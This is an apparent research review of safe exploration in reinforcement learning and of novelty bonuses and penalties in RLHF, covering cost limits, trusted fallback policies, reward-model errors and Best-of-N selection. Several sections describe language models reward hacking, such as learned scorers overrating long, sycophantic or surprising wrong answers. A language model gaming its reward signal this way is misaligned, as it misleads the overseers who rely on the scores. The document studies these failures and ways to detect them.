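A change in costs after exploration shows most clearly what a guarantee of safe exploration covers. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) separates learning into two phases. During exploration, the agent receives no task reward, but it has a cost function $c$ and a limit $\tau$ on the expected cost of each episode. It then stops exploring and receives a reward function, a *new* cost function $c^*$ and a new limit $\tau^*$. It must use what it has learned to calculate a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward within the new limit.

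The agent begins with a baseline policy known to be safe. Suppose the cost limit is 0.2 and the baseline costs at most 0.1. In the version for small environments, the agent adds an error bound to its estimate of the baseline's cost, and follows only the baseline until this total is below 0.15. After that, it may use any policy whose estimated cost plus error bound is at most 0.2. It picks the one with the largest error bound, so that it explores where its model is worst.

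Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every exploratory episode respects the original limit and the final policy respects the new one. They do not claim that exploration respects the new limit, which did not exist during exploration. Suppose a robot explores a house under a limit on collisions, and its owner then adds a cost for walking on wet varnish. The final policy will avoid the varnish, but the robot may already have walked on it many times while exploring, without violating the guarantee.

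This arrangement does make late corrections easier. By the end of exploration, the agent can predict the effects of any policy well enough to obey a cost nobody had thought of before, without gathering more data. But this doesn't help if nobody notices that a cost is missing, and it can't undo harm done before somebody notices.

The agent can learn about policies that would break the limit partly because the limit applies to the expected cost. If a policy has a cost of 1 per episode and the baseline has a cost of 0, following that policy in a fifth of episodes and the baseline in the rest gives an average cost of 0.2. The proof uses such mixtures to show that predictions that are accurate for the permitted policies are also fairly accurate for all the others. An episode can therefore count as "safe" even if the agent deliberately takes a chance of entering a known hazard.

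The title's claim that safety requires almost no extra episodes refers to how the number of episodes grows with the size of the environment and the accuracy required. It omits a factor that depends on how far below the limit the safest policy stays. If that margin is only 0.1 in each phase, the leading term of the upper bound on episodes is 10,000 times as large as without constraints, though the number actually needed may be much smaller.

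### Falling back on a trusted policy

Some methods from 2026 use a trusted policy throughout exploration instead of only at the start. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a method called SOOPER lets a new policy control the robot until

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k) \;+\; \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) \;\ge\; d.$$

The sum is the stated cost so far, with later costs discounted by $\gamma$. $Q$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then hands control to the trusted policy. SOOPER makes the forecast pessimistic by adding $\lambda\lVert\sigma\rVert$, a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, to the cost $c$ of each step. When the total reaches the budget $d$, the trusted policy takes over.

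Suppose the cost budget is 5 and the robot has already used 2 of it. Ignoring the discount, if the forecast adds 1 for stated cost and 2.5 for uncertainty, the total is 5.5 and the trusted policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the uncertainty penalty to 0.5, the total is 3.5 and the new policy may continue. The same uncertainty also adds a bonus to the reward when SOOPER trains the new policy on its learned model. SOOPER therefore encourages the robot to explore uncertain states, but only while the forecast total stays within the budget.

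SOOPER stayed within its limit on all five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those under which the trusted policy was developed. It also learned to steer a real remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it earned about twice the reward of the trusted policy and satisfied the constraint throughout.

None of these tests included a hazard without a cost, but the rule for handing over control suggests what would happen. If nobody had assigned a cost to wet concrete, driving into it would add nothing to the cost so far or to the forecast of specified costs. It might still trigger the trusted policy at first, because the robot couldn't predict how its wheels would behave there. Once the model had learned exactly how the robot sinks, the uncertainty penalty would be close to zero and the new policy could drive in. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*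 notes that the rule allows the robot to visit states that the trusted policy would avoid. The new policy therefore wouldn't have to keep off wet concrete just because the trusted policy habitually did.

The trusted policies in these experiments came from simulators or recorded data and were trained to respect the same stated cost, so they may share its omissions when they take over. A policy copied from careful people might avoid harms that nobody wrote down, but if it stays safe by never going near concrete, it may not have learned how to get out of it.

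In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) drop the novelty bonus. Their agent pursues the task reward and explores only if its planned trajectory would yield less than a required minimum of information. It therefore has no incentive to seek novelty beyond that minimum, though information from an unlisted hazard can still count towards it. For safety, they randomly sample possible models of the dynamics and require the policy to respect the cost limit in all of them. If each sampled model has a 1% chance of being close enough to the truth, 299 samples give a 95% chance that at least one is. In practice, they found that far fewer samples were enough than their theory requires. But all the samples use the same cost function, so a hazard missing from that function has zero cost in every sample.

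A trusted policy can also do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, possibly a human. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run Mentee gets at least as much reward as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. They argue that a mentor may never carry out certain dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor wouldn't recognise the danger. In that case, exploring through the mentor avoids hazards that a cost function would omit and a supervisor would miss.

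This protection covers only exploration. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs, so it may take an action the mentor never took if it expects that action to bring more reward. A stricter agent, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to Kosoy, takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. An unlisted hazard can harm this agent only where the mentor has already taken the same risk, but the agent will never find a better route that the mentor overlooked.

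## The same novelty signal as a bonus and as a penalty in language models

Developers often train language models against a learned score that has the same weakness as a learned cost function. In some studies researchers add a novelty signal to this score, and in others they subtract it.

### A learned scorer and its errors

To build the score, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $\hat r(x,y)$. The usual method assumes that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

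$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y)}+e^{\hat r(x,y')}},$$

so an answer that scores one point more should win 73% of comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this training.

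The comparisons cover the kinds of answers people happened to see. As training makes other kinds more common, the language model may find some whose scores are far too high. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive length and sycophancy among the known results. An overrated answer corresponds to a state whose cost a learned cost function underestimates. In both cases, an error caused by a lack of similar training examples is an extrapolation error.

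The resemblance is limited because the studies in this section have no cost function, no constraint to violate and nothing the model could damage. They count wrong answers to maths and reasoning questions, or comparisons that one model loses to another. These counts can show where a learned score fails, but they don't measure harm.

### One uncertainty, two signs

Hahami and colleagues show how closely the bonus and the penalty are related. They replace the single score with a probability distribution. If it is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score to use in training is

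$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} \quad\text{or}\quad \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ weights the penalty for leaving the reference model, whereas in earlier sections it weighted a novelty bonus. The plus sign comes from an average that gives extra weight to the possibility that the answer is very good. The minus sign comes from assuming an adversary who can shift the distribution towards lower scores but is penalized for each departure from the original.

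Suppose answer A has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.1, answer B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.8, and $\beta$ is 1. B scores higher with the plus sign (1.20 to 1.05), while A scores higher with the minus sign (0.95 to 0.40). If the distribution comes from a finite set of reward models, the exact pessimistic score approaches the lowest of their scores as $\beta$ shrinks, much as the planner in Lavaland assumed the worst at each step.

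This is a derivation without experiments, and it helps only if $\sigma^2$ is large where the scores are unreliable. If ten reward models make the same mistake, the variance is small and neither version corrects the error.

### Paying for surprising answers

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) added a novelty bonus to training on maths problems to stop a language model from settling too early on a few ways of reasoning. They first tried giving each answer a code, much as RLSF does with states, and rewarding rare codes. But most answers received the same code or neighbouring ones, so counting codes hardly distinguished between them.

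They turned instead to the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own words. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question $q$, the bonus is based on

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q).$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 90%, $B$ is 0.11. If it gave every token 50%, $B$ is 0.69. A string of random characters would score higher than any sensible answer, which is the noisy-TV problem in another form. Dai and colleagues warn that unconstrained exploration might encourage reward hacking, in which the model produces surprising answers that are poor or wrong. They therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the original reward $r$:

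$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right).$$

They set $\kappa$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 1, and reduce the weight $\omega_t$ during training. With $r = 1$ for a right answer, $r = -1$ for a wrong one and $\omega_t = 1$, the total reward is between 1 and 1.33 for a right answer and between −1 and −0.67 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore always gets less reward than a right one, however surprising it is.

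That protection depends on $r$ being correct. If a reward model mistakenly gave nonsense a score of 3, the cap would allow a bonus of 1. CDE avoids this by using a simple program to compare each final answer with the known solution. The program doesn't check the reasoning, though, and Dai and colleagues suspect that rewarding only final answers makes the intermediate steps less careful.

The bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four sets of maths problems from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. When the bonus's weight stayed constant during training, the average remained at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly.

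The bonus also helped the model stay more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, although the task reward did not account for confidence. During ordinary training, this difference gradually disappeared. The bonus helped preserve it because a confident mistake receives a smaller bonus than a hesitant one, so training discourages confident mistakes more.

Another version of CDE bases the bonus on disagreement among several networks that predict future reward. With 4 to 16 networks, average accuracy was about two points higher than the 46.5% that the corresponding method reached without a bonus. The disagreement shrank during training and was smaller on the training problems than on new ones, as expected of a signal that measures familiarity.

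### Steering towards rare answers

CDE has no reward model whose errors could misdirect training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) studies exploration with a reward model that developers refit in rounds. In each round, the language model produces pairs of answers, an evaluator picks the better answer in each pair, and the developers update both models. They add the bonus when fitting the reward model, which must match the evaluator's choices while also making $\kappa L_{\text{bonus}}$ large.

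Li and colleagues first prove that an existing theoretical form of such bonuses fails to encourage exploration. That form raised the highest total reward the language model could achieve under the reward model, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference model, so the extra reward goes to answers that are already common. With the usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the bonus has no effect on the set of policies that training can produce. Practical versions still often worked because their designers had approximated or adapted the formula.

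A bonus should push harder towards an answer the rarer it is. Li and colleagues build a family of bonuses that satisfy this condition. The simplest, leaving out constants, is

$$L_{\text{bonus}} = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the reference model. This pushes every answer down, but an answer that the reference model gives 20% of the time is pushed down 200 times as hard as one that it gives 0.1% of the time. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the rare answers gain. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to the rejected answer in each pair so that it doesn't make preferred answers less likely.

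With the KL penalty but without the novelty bonus, one language model beat its starting version in 78.4% of comparisons. Adding different forms of the bonus raised this to between 79.7% and 81.0%. For another model, the win rate rose from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0%. A separate reward model took the place of the human evaluators in training. The bonus had little effect on how varied the wording was, and performance fell when the bonus was too large.

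The gains were larger on problems chosen to need exploration. Li and colleagues removed every maths problem that the reference model could solve in two attempts, which left about 12,000 for training, and used a program to check the answers. On three test sets, the average chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%. A bonus for rare answers helps most when right answers are rare and can be checked reliably.

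### Subtracting novelty from the score

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use novelty as a penalty. They start from Best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. A language model generates $N$ answers to a question, and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Generating more answers raises the chance of getting a good one, but also of getting a bad one that the reward model overrates. If 0.5% of answers are of that bad kind, a set of 512 has a 92% chance of including at least one.

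Their method, called caution, trains a predictor much as RND does, but on a different target. It learns to reproduce features from the reward model's own early layers. The training data are the language model's answers to up to 5,000 training questions, and after that the predictor stays fixed. Its error on a new answer measures how unusual the answer is, and the program selects the answer with the highest value of

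$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ stands for the reward model's features and $P$ for the prediction. Yu and colleagues put the score and the error on the same scale before combining them.

The language model had 3 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives each method's share of correct answers at its best $N$, then at $N=512$.

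| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Novelty penalty only | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues say accuracy with caution rose with every increase in $N$, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

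On BigBench-Hard, choosing the best of 512 answers with the reward model produced a right answer less than 2% of the time. Ignoring the reward model and using only the penalty, which picks the most familiar answer, worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model responded mainly to superficial signs of quality on problems much harder than its training data. At $N=1$, all three methods have the accuracy of a randomly drawn answer, which can't be above the reward model's peak of 17.3%. The penalty alone reached 22.9%, so familiar answers were right more often than random ones.

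### What counted as unusual

Many of the answers the penalty caught were badly formatted. The GSM8K prompt required the model to put its final number after four hash signs. One long, orderly answer to a problem about laundry omitted the hash signs and gave 50 pounds instead of the correct 100. The reward model ranked it first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

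Yu and colleagues acknowledge that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number, and that the penalty at least filters out those in the wrong format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting missing hash signs, which a one-line program could do. Giving high scores to answers that didn't follow an explicit instruction is still an error of the reward model, but a milder one than failing to recognise bad reasoning. The results don't separate the two errors.

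Predictors that matched the reward model's features more accurately were often worse at this job. The most accurate predictors had about half the error of the simpler networks, but accuracy at $N=512$ was 78.4% to 80.2% with them, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler networks. Yu and colleagues believe that the more accurate predictors also learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers.

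### Random features do much worse

The Atari agent's bonus came from a target network with random weights. Yu and colleagues tested that version as well, increasing the penalty's share of the combined score from 0 to 1:

| Penalty's share | Peak, reward model's features | Peak, random features | $N=512$, reward model's features | $N=512$, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
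| 0.2 | 79.5% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Random features gave some protection at $N=512$ but never raised the peak. The method measures novelty the same way with both kinds of features, so its value depends heavily on which differences between answers the features capture. Features from the reward model capture differences that matter for scoring, while random features may capture others. An ordinary RND bonus may therefore track the reward model's errors much less closely than the signal that worked best here.

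Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of caution. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The reward model is also a weighted sum, which matches the true reward on a limited set of directions, called $V$, but may be wrong outside it. The predictor trains only on examples inside $V$, so its error is approximately an answer's distance from $V$. With a suitable penalty weight and large enough networks, caution's advantage over ordinary Best-of-N grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$. As $N$ grows, caution's shortfall from the best available answer also becomes negligible relative to that answer's reward.

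These assumptions already link novelty to error. The reward model makes mistakes only in directions absent from the predictor's training, as if the cleaning robot's cost function had gaps only in the cellar. The true reward also doesn't depend on those directions, so leaving $V$ can never improve an answer, and a planner could avoid everything unfamiliar without missing any reward.

The theorem doesn't match the experiments closely either. It concerns random target networks, which performed poorly in practice. In its simplified setting, ordinary Best-of-N achieves a fixed fraction of the best available reward, about 71% if the reward model's errors vary as much as the true reward does. The best available reward rises with $N$, so ordinary Best-of-N keeps improving. The theorem explains why caution could be better, but not why accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 71.5%.

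### From a penalty to a bonus

Moving a fifth of the weight to the penalty raised accuracy at $N=512$ from 71.2% to 72.5%. By the covariance formula from the first section, this suggests that the covariance between novelty and true reward was negative, in which case a small bonus for the same signal would have led the program to choose more wrong answers. With random features, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, so a small bonus based on them might have made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues didn't test either bonus.

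The calculation applies to choosing from a fixed set of answers with a fixed reward model. During training with a novelty bonus, the language model's answers change, a bonus like RND's shrinks as those answers become familiar, and evaluators may correct the reward model. The results of caution show that a novelty signal can identify answers that a reward model scores incorrectly, but they don't show that training with a novelty bonus produces worse answers, let alone harm.

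*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which is about training, comes closer to that concern. It argues that as a language model explores more diverse answers, unreliable scores can gain too much influence and cause severe reward hacking. Giving uncertain scores less weight reduced the problem across three datasets. But the comparison was with standard training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a novelty bonus.

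Yu and colleagues suggest that future work could use their detector to reward exploration. With a fixed reward model, this could lead the language model towards the answers that the reward model scores least accurately. If a reliable program checked the answers instead, as in CDE, the same bonus might help the language model find unusual solutions that work.

### When new answers get labels

A penalty for novelty suits situations where nobody will check an answer before someone relies on it. It is less suitable for learning, because an unusual answer that the program never selects may never receive a label, in which case the reward model keeps scoring it wrongly. In the maths problems that Li and colleagues selected, the right answers were ones that the reference model rarely gave, so a strong penalty for unfamiliar answers could have steered the model away from them.

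*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence for exploring with labels. Their system at Google DeepMind requests comparisons in batches of 64 prompts and updates the reward model and the language model after each batch. Several scoring networks estimate how uncertain the reward model is, and the system uses this estimate to choose which answers the evaluator compares, as RLSF uses novelty to choose what gets a label. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional one that used 200,000.

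That tenfold saving came from the whole system, including its constant updates, so uncertainty accounts for only part of it. The thousandfold saving with a million comparisons is an extrapolation. A larger reward model also stood in for the human evaluator in training and in the final assessment, so any fault it overlooked would be missing from both the labels and the results.

Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds an explicit bonus for uncertain answers, calculated from earlier comparisons, and also reports that the model learns more from each new label. Developers could reward uncertainty when choosing which answers to show an evaluator and penalise it when choosing which to show a user.

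The argument for exploring is strongest when the only consequence of a wrong answer is the effort of labelling it. A bad solution to a maths problem does no harm before a program marks it wrong. But if the model outputs a command that a computer runs immediately, such as one that deletes files, any damage happens before the command is labelled. The same is true of a robot that RLSF trains outside a simulator.
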